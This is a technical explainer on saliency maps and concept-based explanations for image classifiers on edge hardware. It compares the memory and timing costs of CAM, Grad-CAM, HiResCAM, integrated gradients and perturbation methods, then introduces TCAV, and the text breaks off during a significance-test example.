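# Concept-based explanations and real-time saliency maps for edge AI

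## Concepts, saliency maps and edge devices

Explainable artificial intelligence studies methods that show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Saliency maps and concept-based explanations are two common types of method for models that work on images. A saliency map is a heatmap of how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A concept-based explanation describes the output through concepts, which are properties with a human name or a recognisable set of examples, such as the texture "striped" or the situation "close to a cyclist".

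Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* that researchers designed many of these methods for computers with plenty of memory and processing power. But a growing number of models run on edge devices. An edge device is hardware that runs a model at the source of its data, such as a microcontroller in a sensor or the computer in a car. An explanation method on such a device has to share memory, power and time with the model it explains.

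### How an image classifier works

MobileNetV3-Small, for example, is an image classifier that Google researchers designed for phones and presented in *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019). Its input is a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The first convolutional layer slides 16 small filters over the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the values underneath it by a fixed set of weights and adds up the results. A simple non-linear function then turns the sum into an activation, which is the number a unit in the network produces for a given input.

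The filters move two pixels at a time, so the layer outputs a feature map, a grid of 112 × 112 positions with 16 activations at each, one per channel. Later layers work on the feature map instead of the picture, and the number of channels tends to grow as the grid shrinks. The last feature map has 7 × 7 positions and 576 channels, or 28,224 activations. Each of the 49 positions corresponds only loosely to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the picture, because its activations depend on a much wider region. Several of the network's blocks also rescale whole channels using averages over the entire grid, so every pixel has some influence on every position.

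To get from this feature map to a decision, the network averages each channel over the 49 positions. The step, global average pooling, leaves 576 pooled features and discards their location. A linear layer then weights and adds the pooled features, with a separate set of weights for each class:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j), \qquad z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{576} w_{c,k}\,p_k$$

Here $A_k(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $p_k$ is the pooled feature, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that links feature $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The result $z_c$ is the logit, the raw score for class $c$ before a final function turns the scores into probabilities. The forward pass is the computation from picture to logits.

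In the standard version of the network, given in the widely used PyTorch library's *Source code for torchvision.models.mobilenetv3*, two linear layers with a non-linear function between them follow the pooling. A single layer suits a small device better. Each pooled feature then affects a logit through a fixed weight, which is required for the class activation map, one of the least computationally demanding kinds of saliency map. A single layer also saves space. The two standard layers hold about 1.6 million of the network's 2,542,856 parameters. Even after quantisation (storing and computing a network's numbers with fewer bits) to one byte per parameter, the full network would not fit on a chip with 2 MB of permanent memory. Removing those layers leaves about 0.93 million parameters, and a new layer for seven classes adds only 4,039.

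Many explanation methods also need a gradient. The gradient of a logit lists, for each input number or each activation in a chosen layer, how fast the logit would rise if that number rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. If the entry for one pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by 1 raises the logit by about 0.02. This estimate holds only for small changes because the network is not linear. Computing gradients takes a backward pass, which works from the output towards the input and needs the activations from the forward pass. Software for microcontrollers normally overwrites those activations as soon as the next layer no longer needs them.

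### Two explanations of one picture

Dehghani and colleagues trained the network to sort close-up photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Suppose it labels one photograph as melanoma, a skin cancer. A saliency map for that label might highlight the lower left edge of the lesion, showing the doctor where the evidence lay. But the edge there could be ragged and contain several colours, with a hair across it, and the map would look the same whichever of these raised the logit. A concept explanation of the same photograph would be a short list of scores, such as high for "ragged border", low for "several colours" and near zero for "hair". These scores identify the property but not its location. Concept maps, which are heatmaps of where in an input the network registers a concept, try to show both.

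For concept-based explanations, someone has to choose the concepts and, usually, collect examples of each. The explanations will leave out any property that nobody thought of. Saliency maps don't need a list of concepts, which is probably one reason most on-device work so far has used them.

A post hoc explanation comes from a procedure applied to a finished model that was not designed to provide explanations. Most saliency maps are post hoc, as are explanations that use concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations. The alternative is to make the explanation part of the network. A concept bottleneck model computes its final decision only from its scores for named concepts, so a wrong score can change the decision. An error in a post hoc explanation does not affect the model's output, so it cannot be detected from the output alone. Class activation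 maps do not fit neatly into either category because they require a network with suitable final layers but play no part in the decision.

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output, or by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. A heatmap that always highlighted the middle of the lesion would look convincing to a dermatologist but carry no information about the network. A faithful heatmap might highlight a ruler at the edge of the photograph, which looks like an error in the explanation but is a fault in the classifier. Dehghani and colleagues scored their heatmaps automatically and propose that medical experts review the best ones, because a heatmap with strong scores may still mislead a clinician. They have not yet carried out that review, and it would not measure faithfulness, because a dermatologist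 compares the heatmap with medical knowledge and cannot see the network's computations.

### Saliency maps that predict human gaze

In vision research, "saliency map" has an older meaning, a prediction of where people will look in a scene. Much of what engineers call real-time saliency hardware makes this kind of prediction. Molin, Thakur and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuromorphic Proto-Object Based Dynamic Visual Saliency Model with an FPGA Implementation*, built a gaze predictor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It processed up to 23.35 frames a second, more than 26 times as fast as the same model in software. One earlier design they review reached 180 frames a second on 640 × 480 video.

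Those speeds don't show how much computation it takes to explain a classifier, because the model of Molin and colleagues doesn't contain one. Its settings come from the physiology of human vision, and it needs no training. A gaze map depends only on the scene, so recordings of eye movements are the right test for it. An explanatory map also depends on a particular network, so retraining that network should change the map, regardless of where people look.

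### Why models run on edge devices, and on which ones

*A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives four reasons for moving image models out of data centres. The delay is short and predictable, the device keeps working when the connection drops, nobody pays to send continuous video to a server, and private pictures stay where they were taken. *Is Low Power Enough?* (Lee, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one uncompressed 5-megapixel image takes about half an hour to send over LoRa, a slow long-range radio link common in field sensors. Processing on the device for one second and then sending a 2 kB result takes 1.73 seconds in total.

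The same arithmetic is also a reason to compute explanations on the device. A 7 × 7 heatmap at one byte per position is 49 bytes, so sending it with the label adds almost no data. If a server computed the heatmap, the device would have to send the picture or the feature map, which would remove much of the benefit of running the model locally.

Two kinds of memory limit which networks fit on a device. Permanent storage, usually Flash on small chips, holds the network's weights. Working memory, which is SRAM on a microcontroller, holds the activations while the network runs. Le and colleagues identify working memory as the tightest constraint on microcontrollers.

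| Class of device | Example | Working memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32F767 | 512 kB | about 155 mW at full speed (estimated) |
| Microcontroller with a neural accelerator | STM32N6 | 4.2 MB on the chip | 515 mW for a whole board (measured) |
| Phone | iPhone 11, from 2019 | 4 GB | limited by battery and heat |
| Embedded board | Jetson Orin Nano | 4 or 8 GB | 7–25 W |
| Robot computer | Jetson Thor | up to 128 GB | 40–130 W |

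The figures for the two Jetson products are NVIDIA's own, and computers for self-driving cars belong at the same end of the range as these products. The phone has about 8,000 times as much working memory as the first microcontroller. Quantisation alone cannot make up for that difference. Even with 8-bit numbers, MobileNetV2, the predecessor of the example network, needs 1.7 MB of working memory at its peak, according to Le and colleagues.

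Power figures for the smallest devices are hard to compare because they are obtained in different ways. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, describes devices that run models on less than 50 mW. The table's 155 mW for the STM32F767 comes from dividing the chip's speed by its efficiency on a standard processor benchmark, both published by its maker, STMicroelectronics. For chips with a built-in accelerator, Le and colleagues give a figure of tens of milliwatts, but Lee and colleagues measured 515 mW on an STM32N6 board because they included the external memory, the voltage regulators and everything else on the board.

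A device that draws more power can use less energy if it finishes sooner. Running the same classifier, that board drew 41 times as much power as a low-power microcontroller without an accelerator, but it finished 300 times faster and used about a seventh of the energy per picture. The comparison favours the microcontroller, because the researchers counted only its processor's own supply. Since energy use grows with running time, an explanation method that doubles the computing time on a given chip roughly doubles the energy of each prediction.

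### What "real time" means

A system works in real time if it delivers every result before the task's deadline. Video at 30 frames a second brings a new frame every 33 ms, so a system that finishes each frame before the next arrives has 33 ms for all its work, including fetching the frame, running the forward pass and computing the explanation.

Whether a given speed is enough therefore depends on the task. The classifier that Lee and colleagues timed took 13.8 ms on the STM32N6, well within the video deadline, and 4.15 seconds on the low-power chip. The slower time is far too slow for video but fast enough for a wildlife camera that takes a picture every few minutes. *Real-Time Smart Self-Mixing Interferometry Sensor With Embedded Neural Network* (2026) describes a laser sensor whose convolutional network took only 1.82 ms on a microcontroller but still missed the sensor's deadline.

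The forward pass may not be the slowest step. The STM32N6 board took 214 ms to move one full 5-megapixel frame into memory, so a video system on that board would need smaller frames.

A deadline also applies to every frame, including the slowest. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) defines latency as the time from when an input arrives to when the output is available, and considers the average and the worst case separately. If a classifier and its heatmap together take 28 ms on most frames and 40 ms on a few, they miss a 33 ms deadline on the slower frames. Many published timings do not show whether a system would meet its deadline on every frame. Those of Lee and colleagues, for instance, are averages over ten runs.

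### The example network on a microcontroller

In a study of how to select an explanation method, Dehghani and colleagues paired MobileNetV3-Small with a generic device profile based on the Cortex-M7, a microcontroller processor core. The profile has 512 kB of SRAM and 2,048 kB of Flash. Matching chips include the STM32F767 at 216 MHz and the STM32H743 at 480 MHz. The researchers reserved 128 kB of SRAM for system software and the program's own needs and 200 kB for the model, leaving 184 kB for explanations. They also reserved 1,500 kB of Flash for the model, leaving 548 kB. These reservations are assumptions, and the researchers did not run the network on a physical chip.

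The 200 kB figure looks too low. At one byte per number, the input image takes about 151 kB and the first layer's output another 201 kB, and both have to be in memory together unless the software processes the image in strips. The total still fits on the chip, and that memory is free again by the end of the forward pass. The last feature map needs only 28 kB, or 113 kB with 32-bit numbers, so there is enough memory to compute an explanation from it.

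Time is the harder limit. The network needs 56 million multiply-adds per picture. At one multiply-add per clock cycle, this would take an estimated 0.26 seconds on the 216 MHz chip and 0.12 seconds on the 480 MHz chip. To meet a 33 ms video deadline, the slower chip would have to complete nearly eight multiply-adds per cycle. *Searching for MobileNetV3* reports a measured time of 15.8 ms for the standard network on one core of the first Google Pixel phone, which leaves about half of each video frame for other work. On the microcontroller, classification alone misses the video deadline. A deadline of one picture a second would be realistic for a device that a doctor holds against the skin, and even the slower chip would then have around 0.7 seconds left to capture the picture and explain the result.

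## How saliency maps are computed and what each kind costs

The computation a saliency map requires depends mainly on how many times the device has to run the network. A class activation map needs one forward pass. Gradient methods add one or more backward passes, and perturbation methods repeat the forward pass hundreds or thousands of times on altered copies of the picture. Some methods avoid both backward passes and repeated forward passes by computing the map directly from the activations, but their maps are not specific to a class.

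### Class activation maps

The example network averages each channel over 49 positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Both steps are sums, so swapping their order leaves the logit unchanged:

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{576} w_{c,k}\,A_k(i,j)$$

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the grid $M_c$ as the class activation map, or CAM. Dividing an entry by 49 gives the amount its position adds to or subtracts from the logit. If the melanoma map has the value 9.8 at one position, that position added 0.2 to the melanoma logit.

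Computing the map for one class takes 28,224 multiply-adds, compared with 56 million for the forward pass. The computation uses the last feature map, which is still in memory when the forward pass ends, and the class weights, which are already in permanent storage. Software then enlarges the 7 × 7 map to the size of the picture and colours it.

CAM requires a network that ends in average pooling and a single linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild three older image classifiers, removing layers near the end of each. They then measured top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The error rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGGnet and from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 19.5% to 26.3%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to bring it down to 20.9%.

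A finer grid made the maps better at locating objects. When the researchers used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the top-5 localization error was 49.3% for GoogLeNet's original 7 × 7 grid and 43.0% for a rebuilt version with a 14 × 14 grid. The example network has a 7 × 7 grid, so its map cannot outline details much smaller than 32 pixels.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks that end in other ways. Where CAM uses a class weight for each channel, Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the logit, averaged over all positions in that channel:

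$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad G_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class. Without this step, the error rate of boxes drawn from the maps rose from 59.7% to 75.0% in one test.

On the example network, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the negative values. Each pooled feature $p_k$ is the average of 49 activations. Raising one of those activations by a small amount raises $p_k$ by 1/49 of that amount, and the logit by $w_{c,k}/49$. The gradient is therefore the same at every position, and averaging it changes nothing:

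$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac{w_{c,k}}{49} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \alpha_{c,k} = \frac{w_{c,k}}{49} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; G_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{M_c(i,j)}{49}\Big)$$

Software normally rescales a heatmap to between 0 and 1 before displaying it, which removes the factor of 49. The device can read the gradients from the last layer's weights, so it does not need a backward pass.

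In the standard version of the network, which has two linear layers, the gradients differ from picture to picture, but the backward pass only has to go through those two layers. They have 1.6 million weights, so the extra work is only about 3% of the forward pass. Getting a finer grid from an earlier layer takes more computation because the backward pass has to reach that layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from progressively earlier layers located objects less well.

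Averaging the gradients can make a Grad-CAM map misleading when they differ between positions. Suppose a network has no pooling and its linear layer has a separate weight for each position. One channel has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions, with weights of −1 and 3, so the first position lowers the logit by 4 and the second raises it by 3. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives a map of 4 and 1, which highlights the first position most even though it lowers the logit.

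Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, fixed this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\,A_k(i,j)$$

In the two-position example, HiResCAM gives −4 and 3, which are the actual contributions. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives the actual contributions for any network in which a single linear layer follows the last feature map, with or without average pooling in between. With average pooling, HiResCAM also reduces to CAM. The proof does not cover networks with two or more linear layers, such as the standard MobileNetV3-Small, and they recommend choosing a network it covers for sensitive uses.

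The proof applies to positions in the feature map, not to pixels. Each position in the example network depends on much more than its own square of the image, so a map can account for the logit exactly and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

Draelos and Carin also asked 42 crowd workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of a picture and a class. The maps came from a network without average pooling, so that the two methods would differ. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object, so the less faithful method was the more plausible one in this experiment. For "sofa", the workers judged Grad-CAM more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13% of the time.

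### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest gradient map is the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every pixel. It takes one forward and one backward pass and has the same resolution as the image. But it usually looks like noise, and methods that clean up the noise can produce maps that barely depend on the class. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues show that one such method, guided backpropagation, gives nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in a picture containing both.

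A gradient can also be zero for an input that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input as an example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 without the input. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of a signal, usually a black picture. It moves from the baseline to the real picture $x$ in $m$ equal steps, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel value:

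$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \frac{s}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

$F$ is the network's output for the class. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, exactly the change in the output. A finite number of steps only approximates this, with five steps giving 0.8 and 50 giving 0.96 if the gradient at the bend counts as zero.

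With enough steps, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline. A device could check this for every explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

A correct total does not guarantee that each pixel gets the right share. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics splits it equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

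The map also depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the picture and the baseline always gets zero attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, the darkest parts of a skin lesion would therefore get almost no attribution, even if the network relied on them.

### Why backward passes are difficult on small devices

A backward pass needs many of the activations that software for small devices normally overwrites during the forward pass, and keeping them takes a lot of memory. In the example network, the first layer alone outputs 200,704 numbers. At 32 bits each they take 803 kB, more than the 512 kB of SRAM in the microcontroller profile that Dehghani and colleagues used. All the convolutional layers together output roughly 1.4 million numbers, or 1.4 MB even at one byte each. Storing fewer activations and recomputing the rest would save memory but take more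 time.

Even on devices with enough memory, a backward pass can be too slow. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, point out that embedded hardware is often barely fast enough to process each video frame, so a full backward pass can make it drop frames. In training, a backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as the activations. A saliency map does not need the weight gradients, so a routine that skips them could be faster.

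Many devices also lack the software to compute gradients, because programs that run finished networks normally leave out the gradient code that training requires. Google states in its documentation that LiteRT for Microcontrollers, its software for running networks on such chips, does not support on-device training. STMicroelectronics describes a procedure for on-device learning in which developers load a separate training graph beside the model to compute gradients.

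One exception is the library described in Texas Instruments' *On-Device Training (ODT)*, which can train some or all of a network's layers on a microcontroller, using 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its supported task is anomaly detection, and it uses gradients to update weights, so an engineer who wanted a saliency map for an image classifier would have to adapt it.

### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the output changes. They need no gradients, so they can run on software that supports only forward passes.

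Occlusion is the oldest of these methods. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The map shows how far this probability falls when the square covers each region. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball".

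Dividing a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 16 × 16 pixel squares gives 196 patches, and each needs a forward pass. Overlapping squares give a smoother map but need more passes. For example, moving a 64 × 64 pixel square in steps of 8 pixels takes 441 passes.

Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two ragged borders is enough for a melanoma diagnosis, covering one barely changes the output. Occlusion can also make an unimportant region look important. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the output may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data.

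Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, in random combinations. Their method draws a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture, shifts it by a random distance and multiplies the picture by it. The value of the saliency map at pixel $\lambda$ is a weighted average over $N$ such masks:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\cdot \mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

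$F(x \odot M_n)$ is the class probability for the masked picture, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, here one half. A pixel gets a high value if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it would work even on an accelerator that does not expose its internal activations.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks for the image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for the image classifier ResNet50. RISE did better than Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion scores, which measure how fast the class probability falls as the highlighted regions are removed and rises as they are restored. Its advantage was smaller in a test of whether the brightest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. On one dataset, with ResNet50, RISE hit the box 88.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for CAM, which needs only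 one forward pass. This test partly measures plausibility, since the network may rely on something outside the box.

Score-CAM uses the network's own channels as masks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed it because gradients can rank channels badly. Of three channels in one of their examples, the one covering an animal's head had the largest gradient weight. But when they showed the network only the region each channel highlighted, the head raised the class score the least.

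The method enlarges each channel of the last feature map to the size of the picture, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the picture by the result. It then runs the network on each masked picture and compares the class score with the score for a baseline picture. A softmax function turns these differences into weights that add up to 1, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the channels. This takes 576 forward passes on the example network.

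Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet pictures by hiding the half of each picture that the map ranked lowest. The score for the class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This test somewhat favours Score-CAM, because Score-CAM also chooses its weights by running the network on masked pictures. Its softmax function makes every weight positive, so the map cannot show that a channel counted against the class. CAM can show this on the example network with a tiny fraction of the computation.

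### Maps from activations alone

Mundhenk and colleagues read a saliency map from the activations during the forward pass. At each position, their method compares the activations $x_1, \dots, x_r$ of all $r$ channels with their mean $\mu$:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\mu\,\log_2\frac{\mu}{x_k}$$

The value is zero if all channels are equally active. It is high if the mean is high and a few channels stand out. Activations that alternate between 1 and 2 give 0.127, and activations that alternate between 2 and 4 give 0.255. Activations that alternate between 2 and 3 give only 0.074 because they vary less relative to their mean, even though that mean is higher than in the first set.

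The method computes one map at each of five resolutions in the network, enlarges them to the size of the picture and averages them, optionally giving later layers more weight. The result is much finer than a 7 × 7 grid.

For ResNet-50, Mundhenk and colleagues estimate that the method adds 0.3% to 1.0% to the operations of a forward pass and needs about 117 kB of extra memory. The percentage refers to operations, not measured time, and the logarithms may be slow on a simple processor. The formula also assumes that no activation is negative. The later layers of MobileNetV3 produce some slightly negative values, which an engineer would have to set to zero first.

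The map does not depend on a class, so a given photograph of a lesion would produce the same map whether the class is melanoma or harmless mole. A region can also be active without affecting the decision. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of a car, the strongest late channel responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel changed the classifier's output the most.

Mundhenk and colleagues therefore also multiplied their map by one from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients separately at each position. They tested the maps by retraining networks on pictures with the highlighted pixels kept or removed. The combined map scored 1.44, against 1.37 for Grad-CAM++ alone and 1.30 for the activation map with its best layer weights. Adding fine detail to the coarse, class-specific Grad-CAM++ map helped a little, but Grad-CAM++ alone still did better than the detailed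 activation map, which ignores the class.

### Comparing the costs

The estimates below assume a forward pass takes 20 ms and a backward pass 40 ms. The forward time is close to the 15.8 ms the Google researchers measured for MobileNetV3-Small on the first Pixel phone. The table leaves out the time to make masks and draw the heatmap, and the one or two extra passes some methods need for the original or baseline picture.

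| Method | Passes per map | Estimated time | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (also Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the example network) | 1 forward | 20 ms | last feature map and class weights |
| Activation map of Mundhenk and colleagues | 1 forward | just over 20 ms | feature maps from several layers |
| Gradient of the logit for each pixel | 1 forward, 1 backward | 60 ms | gradients |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 3 s | gradients |
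| Occlusion, 196 patches | 196 forward | about 4 s | outputs only |
| Score-CAM, 576 channels | 576 forward | about 11.5 s | last feature map and outputs |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 forward | 80 s | outputs only |

Only the first two methods meet a 33 ms video deadline. Someone who wants a single picture explained might wait 3 or 4 seconds, but 80 seconds is too long for most uses. One RISE map would also use about as much energy as 4,000 classifications.

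On the 216 MHz microcontroller, where a forward pass takes an estimated 0.26 seconds, occlusion would take 51 seconds and RISE more than 17 minutes. If the chip must process one picture a second, it has roughly 0.7 seconds left after classification, enough for two more forward passes. That rules out integrated gradients and the perturbation methods. The plain gradient map needs a single backward pass, which would fit in the remaining time at an estimated 0.52 seconds, but the chip has too little working memory to keep all the activations for that pass, and its software normally cannot compute gradients. CAM is therefore the only practical class-specific method in the table.

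### Measured times on laptops and a server

The network may not be the slowest part of a system, as *Enhancing Model Assessment in Vision-based Interactive Machine Teaching* (Zhou and Yatani, 2021) shows. Its browser-based system let people train a classifier by holding objects up to a webcam, and drew the classifier's CAM over the live video. The network was MobileNet v1, an ancestor of the example network, with one new linear layer.

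Each frame took 51 ms on a laptop with a dedicated graphics chip, with 15 ms spent computing the label and the map and 36 ms drawing the result. On a laptop with integrated graphics, each frame took 113 ms, with 45 ms spent computing and 68 ms drawing. The system was fast enough for a person moving a cup in front of a camera, but neither laptop could process 30 frames a second.

The map also showed a fault that was not apparent from the confidence score. In one case the classifier correctly recognised a cup with 72.3% confidence, but the map highlighted the user's neck and face mask, which had been visible in the training pictures.

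In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster alternative to occlusion in a system that detects prostate cancer in microscope slides. They ran the tests on a server with an NVIDIA A40 GPU, so the times do not apply to edge devices. Their network splits each slide into overlapping 512 × 512-pixel tiles and predicts whether the centre of each tile contains cancer. Besides occlusion, they tested CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses fixed rules to pass the output score back through the network to the pixels.

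| Method | One tile | One slide of 1,499 tiles | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 s | 0.99 min | 1.1 GB |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.08 s | 2.19 min | 1.6 GB |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s | 2.20 min | 1.6 GB |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.11 s | 2.98 min | 2.5 GB |
| Occlusion | 1.06 s | 26.87 min | 36.3 GB |

Layer-wise relevance propagation needed more memory than the CAM methods because it has to keep the activations from the forward pass. Occlusion's very high memory use probably comes from processing many altered tiles at once. A small device could process them one at a time, which would reduce memory use but not running time.

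Krebs and colleagues checked faithfulness by altering the most highlighted 10% to 50% of pixels and measuring how far the network's score fell. All three CAM methods did better than occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers then measured how much of each map lay within the regions that occlusion highlighted. HiResCAM agreed well with occlusion throughout, and CAM agreed less well. They treat this overlap as a measure of usefulness because earlier work had found that pathologists could interpret the occlusion maps. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since occlusion did worse than the CAM methods in the faithfulness test.

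The network uses global max pooling, which keeps only the highest activation in each channel, followed by a single linear layer. This structure helps explain why CAM and HiResCAM give different maps. CAM colours every position where a weighted channel is active, including those that pooling discarded, whereas HiResCAM marks only the positions that supplied the highest values, because the gradient is zero everywhere else. Krebs and colleagues note that the proof for HiResCAM does not directly apply to max pooling. The contributions in HiResCAM's map still add up to the logit, apart from the constant, because each pooled feature equals the activation at its peak. Grad-CAM would average the gradients, losing track of which positions supplied the highest values, and would again give the same map as CAM.

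This also means HiResCAM could run on this network without a general backward pass, using only the class weights and the position of each channel's peak. The library the team used for the timings does run a backward pass, which probably explains much of the difference between 0.04 and 0.08 seconds.

Rudolf Nenutil, a pathologist, reviewed the CAM and HiResCAM maps for 87 slides without seeing the occlusion maps. He found that both methods picked out the tissue patterns that indicate cancer, and that CAM also picked out patterns of healthy tissue. HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of the cancer patterns but produced many more false positives. The team chose HiResCAM anyway, and the team's own implementation cut the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. The review can't establish which map is more faithful to the network, because Nenutil compared the maps with the tissue. The false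 positives could be errors in the maps or places where the network mistook healthy tissue for cancer.

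## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), the direction that represents a concept in a layer's activations. Its test, TCAV (testing with CAVs), measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises a class's logit. Later methods such as Visual-TCAV and ConEx also show where the concept appears in the image.

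### Finding the direction for a labelled concept

The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as lesions with ragged borders, and a comparison set, usually random pictures. Software runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. In the example network, average pooling leaves 576 numbers for each picture, so each picture becomes a point in a space with 576 dimensions. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of points:

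$$v\cdot a + b > 0 \;\text{ with the concept}, \qquad v\cdot a + b < 0 \;\text{ without it}$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations, $b$ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the pictures with the concept. The CAV is $v$ scaled to length 1.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Three pictures with ragged borders give (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 7), and three without give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1. If $a$ is a picture's pair of activations, the product $v\cdot a$ is at least 7 for the pictures with ragged borders and at most 3.6 for the others, so a boundary at 5 separates the groups. The same product gives a concept score for any new picture.

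The first check on a CAV is its accuracy on pictures held back from training. In two image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate in every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers. But high accuracy shows only that a layer contains information about the concept. The TCAV score is meant to test whether the network uses that information, which *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate question.

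### The TCAV score and its significance test

The score starts from a directional derivative, the rate at which a logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. For a picture with activations $a$ and a class $c$, it is

$$S_c(a) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{z_c(a+\epsilon v)-z_c(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla z_c(a)\cdot v$$

The last form needs one gradient per picture. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which $S_c$ is positive. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the logit for nearly all of these pictures, and a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none.

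To continue the example, suppose the rest of the network computes the melanoma logit as

$$z = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - 3) - a_1$$

If $a_2$ is above 3, the gradient is (−1, 2) and the directional derivative is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0. If $a_2$ is below 3, the gradient is (−1, 0) and the derivative is −0.6. Of four melanoma pictures with $a_2$ values of 5, 4, 6 and 2, the first three have positive derivatives, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign of each derivative matters, so a derivative of 0.001 would count as much as 1.0.

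Any set of pictures yields a vector, including a set with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random comparison pictures each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. Ten runs with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give

$$t = \frac{0.75-0.5}{0.2/\sqrt{10}} \approx 3.95$$

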